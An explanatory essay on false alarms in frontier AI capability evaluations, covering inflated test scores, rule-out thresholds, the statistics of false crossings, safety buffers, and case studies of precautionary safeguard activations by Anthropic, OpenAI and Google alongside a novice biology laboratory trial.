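# The costs of false alarms when AI capability scores are too high

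## What counts as a false alarm at a capability threshold?

Companies that build the most advanced AI models test them for dangerous abilities, usually before release. These tests, called capability evaluations, measure what a model can do, here mostly in fields like biological weapons or hacking. The developer compares the result with a capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stricter safeguards, a delay or a legal duty. A false alarm occurs when a developer or a government acts as if a model had crossed a threshold when it had not. The opposite error is a missed crossing, where a model that has crossed the threshold keeps the safeguards meant for a weaker model. A missed crossing may do far more harm, but false alarms also do harm, and estimating that harm requires first deciding what counts as a false alarm.

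Thresholds of this kind are common. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Of twelve published company safety policies, nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development. The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 now push large developers to have such policies.

Capability is a proxy for the likelihood and severity of harm, which are what people care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) still recommends that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, because nobody can yet estimate risk reliably. It also notes a drawback: a company that considers only whether a capability could lead to disaster, and not how likely that is, may set its threshold too low, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have improved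 its defences. When a model crosses a badly placed threshold, the alarm is still correct, so better testing would not fix the problem, which lies in the threshold.

### What a crossing triggers

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels for hacking. A model reaches "High" if it can automate whole cyber operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automate finding and exploiting vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards in place before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and build working attacks on them across many well-defended real systems. It also reaches "Critical" if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place during development, and must halt development until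 it has specified what safeguards would be enough. OpenAI was rewriting these April 2025 rules by August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

An inflated test score becomes a false alarm only when someone acts on it. OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds", or pass marks, for its automated tests beforehand, and a committee of company leaders then reviews the results along with any doubts about the method. The committee can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, or ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to draw out the dangerous ability.

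### Scores that are too low and scores that are too high

Evaluators have worried most visibly about under-elicitation, which is testing that fails to draw out a model's full ability and so gives too low a score. Anthropic admitted in October 2024, in the public update log for its safety policy, that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best one (Anthropic, 2026). It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be small. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model might do in the world, because people keep finding better ways to use models after release.

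Upward bias is a systematic error that makes measured capability higher than real capability. Chance can also raise a score, but its effect averages out over repeated runs, while bias remains. If test questions have leaked into the training data, a model can reproduce answers that it could not have worked out. A lenient grader gives credit for work that would fail in practice. Simplified tasks leave out obstacles that stop real attackers, such as a defender monitoring the network. A virology quiz measures knowledge, which readers of the score may mistake for the ability to get an experiment to work.

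The simplified task and the quiz have the same defect, which lies more in how the score is interpreted than in how it is measured. The score may be accurate for the task the testers set. As *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues for AI evaluation in general, the link between an observable measure and the broader ability behind it is an assumption that someone has to validate.

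In the post introducing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly and easily. It can therefore no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but it does not think the passes make a strong case that the risk is high either. It also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

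A quiz used in this way is a rule-out test. A model that fails it is below the threshold, but a model that passes is not necessarily above it. Rule-out tests are useful because they take little effort to run. The policy Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which it has since replaced, included an explicit rule-out test for the automation of AI research (Anthropic, 2024). If a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, Anthropic would consider the research threshold ruled out. A model that could do them would need the full test. Treating a pass as a finding that the model has crossed the threshold can easily cause a false alarm, even when the test worked as intended.

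### The four outcomes

Setting the decision against the truth gives four cases.

| | The model has crossed the threshold | The model has not crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer acts as if it had** | Correct alarm | False alarm |
| **The developer treats it as below** | Missed crossing | Correct all-clear |

False alarms need to be counted as well as misses. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), which is about people who check the work of automated systems, recommends recording both, because otherwise a checker who rejected everything would appear to have perfect detection. A developer that applied its strictest safeguards to every new model would likewise record no misses.

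The same paper uses a standard formula for how well a checker tells the two columns apart:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here the hit rate is the share of real problems that the checker catches, the false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases it wrongly flags, and z converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. Catching 90 percent of problems while flagging 5 percent of sound cases takes a d′ of about 2.93. If the checker may flag 20 percent of sound cases, about 2.12 is enough. Similarly, a developer whose test distinguishes poorly between models above and below a capability threshold can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, while a better test can reduce both. These figures can't be applied to capability thresholds, because too few models have come near any one threshold, with their true status known afterwards, for anyone to estimate the rates with much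 confidence.

The table also assumes that a model either crossed the threshold or didn't, and that someone can find out which. This is often doubtful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticizes one company for basing thresholds on "material uplift" without giving a number for what is material. (Uplift is how much better people perform a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet.) Without a number, two careful people can look at the same trial and disagree about whether the alarm was false. It is even harder for outsiders to judge, because companies often rely on private tests, as Anterola and colleagues point out.

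Whether an alarm is false also depends on whose threshold is used. OpenAI's High level for hacking depends on what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold depends on how much expected harm the model adds. One model can therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's without either company making an error. "False alarm" has a clear meaning only relative to a named threshold, and some alarms will have to remain unresolved.

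### Four things that people confuse

In a wrong classification, the developer concludes that the model has crossed the threshold when it has not. This is the simplest kind of false alarm, provided that someone acts on the conclusion.

In a precautionary activation, the developer applies stricter safeguards because it cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, but it does not claim that the model has. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Its 2024 policy required this approach: if the company could not show that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. If such a model later proves to be below the threshold, the activation was a false alarm, because the developer acted as if the model had crossed. But the developer said nothing untrue, so it would be unfair to cite the case as an example of a company misjudging its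 model. If the model proves to be above the threshold, the activation was a correct alarm.

When a safeguard wrongly blocks a harmless request, such as one from a programmer fixing a security hole, the error concerns one user and one question. Developers often call these errors "false positives", which makes them easy to confuse with errors about the model. They can happen whether the model is above or below the threshold. When OpenAI was preparing to release Astra, which it had by then placed at the Critical level for hacking, it warned that the safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for misuse, as reported in Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Such mistakes would be errors about users and would not show that Astra's classification was wrong.

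A public warning is overstated if it claims more than the evidence supports, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. Suppose a company announces that it cannot rule out a dangerous ability, and an official repeats this as "the model can shut down the power grid". The official has overstated the warning even if the model did cross the threshold. A false alarm can also occur without an overstated warning, as when a company tells the public exactly how unsure it is, applies its safeguards, and later learns that the model was below the threshold.

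### Reasonable, early and false

An alarm can be reasonable when someone raises it and still turn out to be false. Suppose a developer applies safeguards to ten models, each with a 30 percent chance of having crossed the threshold. About seven of the alarms will be false. Whether the developer chose well depends on the burden of the safeguards and the harm a miss would have caused, which the number of false alarms doesn't show. A broken test can also lead to a correct alarm by luck, as when a leaked test pushes a model's score over the line and the model happens to have crossed the threshold anyway.

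Early alarms are a separate case, because the evidence that confirms them comes later. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, after preliminary tests and expert assessments of Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements, and extended monitoring to all of the model's uses as an agent, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were ready. On September 1, after more evidence and further tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model did meet the threshold. By that finding, the August alarm was correct and came 25 days before the confirmation. Without it, the alarm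 would have looked like a good candidate for a false one, because OpenAI would have restricted and slowed its work without finding that the model met the threshold.

The case is harder when a developer puts safeguards on a model that turns out to be below the threshold, and the next model crosses it. The alarm about the first model was still false, but much of the engineering would have been necessary a few months later, so it would be odd to count all of it as waste.

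### Counting the cost

The cost of a false alarm is what someone spent or lost beyond what a correct classification would have required. A correctly classified model would usually still need some safeguards, possibly considerable ones, which are not part of that cost.

Suppose OpenAI wrongly treats a model that belongs at its High level as Critical. The release slips by eight weeks, and preparing the High safeguards would have taken three, so the false alarm caused five weeks of the delay. The stricter filters block five harmless requests in every thousand, and the High filters would have blocked one, so the false alarm accounts for the other four. (All of these figures are invented.) For the model whose successor crosses the threshold, under the rule, the false alarm accounts for the expense of doing the work sooner and anything that users of the first model lost in the meantime, but not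 for work the successor would have needed anyway. The alarm was still false even if the engineers learned something useful from the early start, though that benefit should be set against the losses.

Under the rule, Astra's false-alarm cost is zero if the September finding stands and the August measures did not exceed what the Critical level called for, no matter how much OpenAI spent or how long the release was delayed. A security researcher whose harmless request is blocked by Astra's filters suffers a real loss, but it doesn't count as a false-alarm cost either, because it results from protecting people from a dangerous model, or from doing so with clumsy filters. Such cases still help show how large a false alarm's cost could be, because the same filters on a model that had never crossed the threshold would block much the same harmless requests without the protection that justified them.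 Any of those requests that the model's proper safeguards would have let through would then count toward the false alarm's cost.

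## How does an inflated score push a model over the line?

Precautionary activations come from policies that require developers to show that stricter safeguards are unnecessary, as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did. To keep a model on ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to show that it was unlikely to reach any capability threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements in how people use models. This meant mapping the likely routes to harm, presenting strong test evidence that the model lacked the skills those routes need, trying hard to draw those skills out, and forecasting how far scores would rise before the next round of tests. Otherwise, the stricter safeguards applied. Anthropic predicted in a footnote that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were "not demonstrably close" to a threshold but would get the stricter safeguards anyway.

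Under such a rule, a high score does harm by removing an argument for ruling out a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 distinguishes rule-out tests from rule-in tests, which set a higher bar and require consistent, reliable performance. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide based on all the evidence, so even a pass on a rule-in test isn't decisive. On one set of virology tasks, a model scoring below 50 percent is below the threshold for helping people with basic technical training to make weapons, a score above 80 percent counts toward a rule-in, and anything in between calls for more evaluation.

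Suppose a model would score 45 on a fair version of these tasks, and leaked questions add ten points. A score of 55 is far below the rule-in threshold, but it is above the rule-out threshold, so the developer loses the evidence of safety that is easiest to obtain. If no other evidence can replace it, the developer applies the safeguards. Inflation does most harm in rule-out tests because the score only has to pass the lower threshold to have this effect, even if nobody believes the model is dangerous.

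The loss can also affect later models. Anthropic found that its automated biology tests for the next threshold up were largely saturated, meaning scores were too high for the tests to help rule out the capability. It also left out tests that had saturated on the previous model. If leaked answers or a lenient grader had caused the saturation, evaluators would lose that evidence for every later model too, unless someone repaired the tests.

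Still, a passed rule-out test doesn't always lead to safeguards. Claude Opus 4.6 roughly reached the marks on Anthropic's tests for automating AI research, but Anthropic judged it below the threshold based on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. For biology, Anthropic relied on expert testers and trials with human participants, but such evidence can also be unclear. By June 2026, Anthropic was calling its finding that Claude Mythos 5 fell below the threshold for novel weapons "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence on a later model, pointed to the dependence on evaluations that take a lot of human work.

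Tests may not be able to rule anything out. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests give only lower bounds on ability, since better techniques may always draw out more. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws. With better supporting software, the same model exploited 71 percent on one attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise calls current tests insufficient to rule out a given harmful capability. If so, a company that took its rule-out duty literally would have to put safeguards on almost everything, so in practice "ruled out" has to mean something like "unlikely enough".

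Barnett and Thiergart also hold that completing a task proves a model can do it, which is true only if the success is genuine. If the answer was leaked or the grader was lenient, the supposed lower bound on the model's ability is too high.

Anthropic has since loosened the link between scores and duties. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't specify in detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and instead asks developers for strong arguments for safety. An inflated score can still weaken such an argument, but it is harder to say by how much.

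### One test with an upward bias

The size of the effect is easier to see with numbers. Suppose a developer treats any score of 60 or more as a crossing, and a model's true ability is 52, meaning that it would average 52 over many fair versions of the test. Any one result will differ from 52 by chance. The standard error, which measures the typical size of that difference, is 5. If results follow a bell curve around the true value, then

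chance of a false crossing = 1 − Φ((threshold − true ability − bias) / standard error)

where Φ is the share of the bell curve below a given point. Without bias, the threshold is 1.6 standard errors above the model's ability and the chance is about 5 percent. An upward bias of 6 points cuts the distance to 0.4 standard errors, and the chance rises to about 34 percent.

Factories have the same problem when they approve a production process from a limited sample. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) uses the same bell-curve approximation and notes that a process exactly at the line passes about half the time. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) adds that, with a fixed pass line, both kinds of error vary with the true capability and the sample size. So it makes little sense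 to quote a test's false-alarm rate without specifying the model's true ability. Inflation matters mostly for models that are already fairly close to the line. For a model whose true ability is 40, the same 6-point bias raises the chance of a false crossing only to about 0.3 percent.

Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't remove the bias. Four times as many would roughly halve the standard error to 2.5. For the model at 52, the chance of a false crossing would then be almost zero without the bias, but still about 21 percent with it. For a model at 56, the bias raises the expected score to 62, above the line, so the extra questions increase the chance of a false crossing from about 66 percent to about 79 percent.

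These figures are for the net bias. If weak testing methods lower the score by 4 points and leaked questions raise it by 6, the net bias is 2 points and the chance is about 12 percent. A developer that removed only the leaked questions would get too low a score.

### Several tests, and the best of several runs

Developers usually run more than one test. If n independent tests each have a chance q of a false crossing, and any one of them can trigger safeguards, the chance of at least one false trigger is

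1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With three tests like the one above, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 16 percent without bias and 72 percent with it. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), which applies the formula to screening people for suspicious patterns, estimates that a system becomes unreliable when nq, the number of tests multiplied by the false alarm rate of each, reaches around 1. For the three biased tests, nq is 1.03.

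The formula assumes that the three tests err independently, which is a strong assumption. If they always erred together, the chance would stay at 34 percent, and real tests of the same model in the same field probably fall between these two cases. The formula also assumes that one bad score is enough to put the model over the line, but in practice a committee would weigh the results.

Reporting the best of several runs has a similar effect. Anthropic reports the best of five runs for the virology tasks. If five independent runs each had the same noise as the test in the example, the best would reach 60 about 25 percent of the time, even if no single run were biased. Anthropic also tests several snapshots, which are versions of the model saved during training, and reports the highest biology score among them. Some snapshots were better at biology and others at hacking or autonomous work, so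 the combined results can describe a model that is stronger overall than any actual snapshot.

Using a best-of-five score makes sense because attackers can try more than once, and Anthropic wants to estimate the most a model can do. The score is inflated only if people read it as average performance or compare it with a mark set for average performance. But noise does seem to matter at this scale. On one virology task, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79, against a rule-in mark of 0.80, while two earlier models had scored 0.845 and 0.89, even though Anthropic considered Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model so far. The drop may reflect a real weakness on that task, but chance seems at least as likely.

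### How often an alarm is right

The chance that a safe model triggers an alarm is a different quantity from the chance that an alarm is false. The second also depends on the base rate, which is the share of tested models that have truly crossed. Suppose one model in ten has, the test catches 90 percent of those, and every other model resembles the one at 52. Out of 1,000 models:

| | No bias | Bias of 6 points |
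|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms, from 100 models above the threshold | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms, from 900 models below it | about 49 | about 310 |
| Share of alarms that are right | about 65% | about 22% |

For simplicity, the table keeps the test's sensitivity, the share of real crossings it catches, at 90 percent, but an upward bias would raise that too. If the dangerous models all had a true ability of about 66, the test would catch roughly 90 percent of them without bias and about 99 percent with it. The higher catch rate would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 22 percent to only about 24 percent, because so few models are dangerous.

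The other simplification, putting all 900 safe models at 52, matters more because it makes them all near misses. If half of them were far too weak to trigger the test, about 78 percent of alarms would be right without bias and 37 percent with it. The same inflated test also produces a larger share of false alarms when crossings are rarer. If half of all tested models had crossed, even the biased test's alarms would be right about 72 percent of the time. Nobody knows what share of tested models has actually crossed any of these thresholds, and these percentages aren't estimates of how many past alarms were false.

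### Safety buffers

Some alarms are early by design. In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic set its tests to trigger slightly below the level of ability that worried it. It planned to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method. Without a margin, a model that narrowly missed triggering one test could pass the dangerous level before the next. Anthropic therefore aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, larger than the gap between tests. If all went well, the first model to trigger the test would still be below the level of concern, and Anthropic would pause training and deployment unless the safeguards were ready.

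The scoring added further caution. In the tests of autonomous ability, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, because Anthropic expected that a model succeeding 10 percent of the time could easily be improved. Passing half the tasks was enough to trigger the response. The one-in-ten rule is a sensible correction for under-elicitation, but it also magnifies grading errors. If a grader wrongly accepts 5 percent of failed attempts, a model that can never do a task still has about a 40 percent chance of passing it within ten tries.

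A buffer and an inflated score simply add up. In the earlier example, suppose that 60 is the real level of concern and the developer sets the trigger at 56. For the model at 52:

| | Shift toward the trigger | Chance of triggering |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 points | about 5% |
| Buffer only | 4 points | about 21% |
| Bias only | 6 points | about 34% |
| Buffer and bias | 10 points | about 66% |

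The developer chose the 4 points and can account for them when it interprets the result, but it may not know about the other 6. If it doesn't, it believes its margin is 4 points when it is really 10. Adding more of these margins (engineers call them guard bands) elsewhere makes the total even harder to work out.

Anthropic's 2023 policy provided for false alarms. If a test triggered before the next safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate whether the test had been "overly conservative", defined as creating a buffer greater than six times. If it had been, and the model was not close to the danger level, Anthropic would build new tests and revise the policy before resuming training. This would correct the false alarm, but only after the pause had delayed training.

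The 2025 policy gave no such multiple. Anthropic instead left headroom in its assessments in case someone stole or modified the model in the months after testing and made it more capable. It admitted that these effects were very hard to estimate, so outsiders would also struggle to tell how much of a later alarm came from the headroom. A buffer also doesn't guarantee a timely warning, because, as Barnett and Thiergart object, the warning signs may appear at the same time as the dangerous ability or after it. A developer using the same buffer for every model could therefore get false alarms on some and miss a real crossing on another.

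### Formal models of detection

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, put the problem of missed crossings into mathematical form. They place danger on a single scale and give each point on it a detection rate, r, for how well the tests cover that level. The estimate of a model's danger is the highest level that any test detects. If the threshold is y* and the model's true level is y, the chance of missing the crossing is

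exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from y* to y

In an illustration by Bova and colleagues, the scale runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. With a steady detection rate of 0.5, a model at the top of the scale has just under a 10 percent chance of escaping detection. If the rate drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has had the resources to build harder tests, the chance rises to about 40 percent. This kind of calculation can show where more testing would reduce misses. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate of ability and tests of more severe dangers.

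False alarms can't occur in Bova and colleagues' mathematical model. It assumes that any test aimed above an AI model's true level fails, so no test can detect a crossing that hasn't happened. They made this assumption to keep the mathematics manageable, and they suggest relaxing it in later work. They also list motivated reasoning as an obstacle to good testing, as when a developer facing a deadline dismisses early warnings as false positives. That is a real danger, but in their model such a dismissal is always wrong, whereas with inflated tests some dismissals would be right.

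Relaxing the assumption could change the results considerably. Suppose that tests above the threshold also produced false detections at a rate of 0.05 per unit of danger, a tenth of the rate of real ones. Across the five units from 5 to 10, a model below the threshold would then have about a 22 percent chance of triggering an alarm. Building more tests at the severe end would reduce misses but could raise this figure. The estimate of danger in the simulations never goes down, so a false detection would never be corrected.

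Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, give a result on the probability of false alarms under stated assumptions. But their framework monitors a system already in use, comparing the system's behaviour with what a statistical model predicted. That stream of behaviour isn't available for a capability test before release.

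## Have precautionary activations turned out to be false alarms?

Since May 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all put stricter safeguards on models because they couldn't rule out that the models had crossed a capability threshold. Google later concluded that its model had been below the threshold, which makes that precautionary activation a false alarm by Google's own account. Nobody has settled the other cases. The most useful later evidence is a laboratory trial in which AI models helped novices much less than experts had expected, although the trial was too small to exclude a moderate effect.

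### The biology activations

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards than any earlier Claude model had. The safeguards were meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic stated in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) that it had not determined whether Opus 4 needed them.

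The closest thing to a direct measurement was an exercise in which Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had Opus 4 with its safeguards removed. The internet group's plans scored 25 percent on average and the Opus 4 group's scored 63 percent, an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic's own analysis held that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more would add significant risk. Although Opus 4's uplift was within the acceptable range and every participant made critical mistakes, Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out that the model had crossed the capability threshold.

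That caution makes sense with groups this small. Had the internet group averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the uplift would have been about 2.9. But the exercise could hardly have shown that Opus 4 was above the threshold. With the internet group at 25 percent, even perfect plans would have given an uplift of only 4, short of the mark of 5. (Anthropic also had an alternative mark of 0.8 in "raw uplift". If that means the gap between the two groups' scores, it was out of reach too.)

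The other tests gave mixed results. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, just over the rule-in threshold of 0.80, and 0.72 on the other. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, well short of the threshold of 27 and one fewer than its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also beat the experts' average on a multiple-choice virology test, but so had its predecessor, and Anthropic considered that test saturated. Specialists from the consulting firm Deloitte questioned the model for three days. They reported substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also said the model made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

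Inflated scores probably weren't the main cause of this activation. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic had decided to put the stricter safeguards on its next leading model even if it had not yet found them necessary. It wanted to have them ready before it needed them and to start improving them in use. Anthropic did find some leaked answers while testing Opus 4, but they were in computational biology tasks meant for the next threshold up, which it judged the model to be far below.

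Anthropic switched on classifiers, separate AI models that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of information about biological weapons. It also paid outsiders to report ways around them and offered exemptions to vetted organisations. To stop thieves from copying the model, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

Two months later OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm, and OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. It argued that earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High, and that several improvements that each look minor can together bring a model to the threshold. This is reasonable, but the same argument would apply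 to every later model, and it doesn't help identify which model actually reached the threshold.

OpenAI's measurements were mixed as well. On 350 virology questions, the agent did no better than earlier models, though all of them beat the human average. On questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols, it scored higher than any other model but below the median expert. SecureBio, an organisation that tests models for biological risks, put it at about the level of OpenAI's earlier o3 model, except on tasks that required searching many sources. On ten such questions, the agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts thought the agent could greatly help people who already had laboratory experience, but they also found mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

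The protocol questions provide a real example of upward bias. A model that can browse may look an answer up instead of working it out. OpenAI had reported a score of 43 percent for o3 with browsing, just above the median expert's 42 percent, but o3 fell below the expert after OpenAI removed more of the contamination. The inflated score did not lead to a precautionary activation. However, a developer relying on that comparison would have had one less reason to conclude that the model was below the threshold, because of leaked answers.

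OpenAI had ChatGPT agent refuse requests that might help someone make a biological weapon, and had experts review suspicious ones. One staff member thought releasing the model without such measures would have been "deeply irresponsible", according to Fortune (2025). With GPT-5 in August, OpenAI again activated the High safeguards for biology without definitive evidence, and has continued to do so with later models.

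Google sets an alert threshold below each of its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels, as a safety buffer. On August 1, 2025, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model provided uplift at some stages of some routes to harm, and Google needed more study to decide whether it had reached the critical level. Meanwhile, Google took what it called a precautionary approach by blocking dangerous answers, monitoring for serious misuse, and limiting or disabling abusive accounts.

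According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), the company at first could not rule out that Deep Think had reached the critical level, but three months later further analysis had confirmed that it had not.

Between the two statements, however, Google DeepMind (2025) had revised its definitions to identify the threats that most need strict measures. In August, a model reached the critical level if it could significantly help someone with few resources, substantially increasing their ability to cause mass casualties. By November, it had to give people with low to medium resources enough uplift, in a set of reference scenarios, to add expected harm on a severe scale. Google did not specify which definition it used when it cleared Deep Think. If it used the new one, the model was below the new threshold, but the August alarm was not necessarily false.

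Google's alerts for hacking should not be counted as false alarms, because the models did reach the alert threshold and Google still judged each of them to be below the critical level. It kept safeguards on anyway. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold first, then Deep Think, then Gemini 3 Pro. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' published documents, records the same result for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models seemed to be getting closer to the critical level, since Deep Think solved 4 of the 12 hard challenges in one set and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. But on a newer set of 13, Gemini 3 Pro completed none from start to finish.

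### An activation for hacking

GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for hacking. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI lacked "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

OpenAI had concluded from past cyberattacks that caused severe harm that an attacker needs to find serious flaws, run an attack from start to finish, and do so consistently. It had a test with a pass mark for each skill. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three, after GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on consistency. OpenAI describes passing all three as necessary but not sufficient for the High level, so the results could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached that level, but they did not confirm it either.

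The new model showed little or no measured improvement on some tests. It did no better than its predecessor at finding flaws in professional-level hacking puzzles. On the consistency test, it scored 90 percent and its predecessor 87, a gap of about one of the 34 challenges OpenAI ran, which is small enough that chance could easily matter.

All three tests are also easier than the attacks they are meant to represent. The puzzles follow scripted paths, the consistency test covers only web applications, and the simulated networks have no defenders to notice an intruder and respond. Because of these limits, which OpenAI itself listed, passing the tests is weaker evidence that a model could do what the High level requires.

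OpenAI also raises some scores deliberately. When it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that a cautious model doesn't look less able than it is. Suppose a model refuses 30 percent of the questions and gets 80 percent of the others right. It would score 56 percent if refusals counted as wrong and 86 percent if they counted as right, when its real ability is probably closer to 80. The size of this upward bias depends on how often a model refuses. On one biology test, GPT-5.2 Thinking refused about 30 percent of the time and GPT-5.3-Codex refused 8.3 percent. At the lower rate, the model in the example would score less than two points above 80.

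### A trial with real novices

The biology thresholds concern what people can do with a model's help, which test questions can measure only indirectly. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured it in a laboratory. Their trial, for the nonprofit Active Site, is the largest public one of its kind. They randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet only (76 people).

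From late June to late August 2025, each person could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Working alone and without instruction, they attempted five tasks that together model the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, helped fund the trial and advised on it but had no authority over its design.

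Hong and colleagues' main outcome, registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks. Of the 77 people with AI models, 4 did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The P value was 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, the group using them would do at least this well about 76 percent of the time.

On most of the individual tasks, the group with AI models did somewhat better, as the figures in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* show:

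| Task | With AI models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |

The cell culture result came close to the usual standard for statistical significance (P = 0.059). It passed that standard among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, of whom about 80 percent succeeded with AI models and 62 percent without. People with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues broke the four main tasks into smaller steps and found the group with models ahead at 21 of 22, while Active Site's plain-language summary gives 16 of 17. Neither count is as strong as it looks, because the steps aren't independent. Someone who reaches the fourth step of a task must have got past the third, so an early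 lead can carry through to later steps.

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that AI models made success 1.32 times as likely on the three core tasks together (95 percent interval 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.42 times as likely on a typical task of this kind (0.74 to 2.62). Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, but they estimated the probability of some benefit at 78 percent for the core tasks and 86 percent for a typical one. A modest benefit is the most likely reading, though this analysis deserves less weight than the main outcome because they chose it after the trial.

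The trial had less statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) than its designers had intended. They had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they actually saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI models doubled novices' odds of success, and a 73 percent chance if they tripled them.

Larger effects are harder to reconcile with the result. Anthropic's threshold for acceptable risk was an uplift of 2.8, which would raise the share of people finishing from 6.6 percent to about 18 percent, slightly more than tripling the odds. The trial would probably have detected that, and an uplift of 5 would have been very hard to miss. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic applied its threshold to written plans and the trial measured laboratory work. But Anthropic considered written plans a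 much weaker stand-in for a real attempt, so the trial is, if anything, closer to the risk the threshold was meant to limit.

The trial is also directly relevant to the activations, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 without its safety classifiers from the first day, and could also use GPT-5 for the last two weeks. Opus 4 was one of many models available, so the trial can't isolate its effect. Still, if Opus 4 had made novices several times as likely to succeed, the results should have shown some sign of it, unless participants hardly used it or used it badly.

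The participants with AI models may well have used them badly. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although showing a model a photograph of an experiment is an obvious way to find out what went wrong. The models often gave wrong answers on the cloning task, and novices would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. But people who used the models more did no better at cell culture, so encouraging more use might not have changed much.

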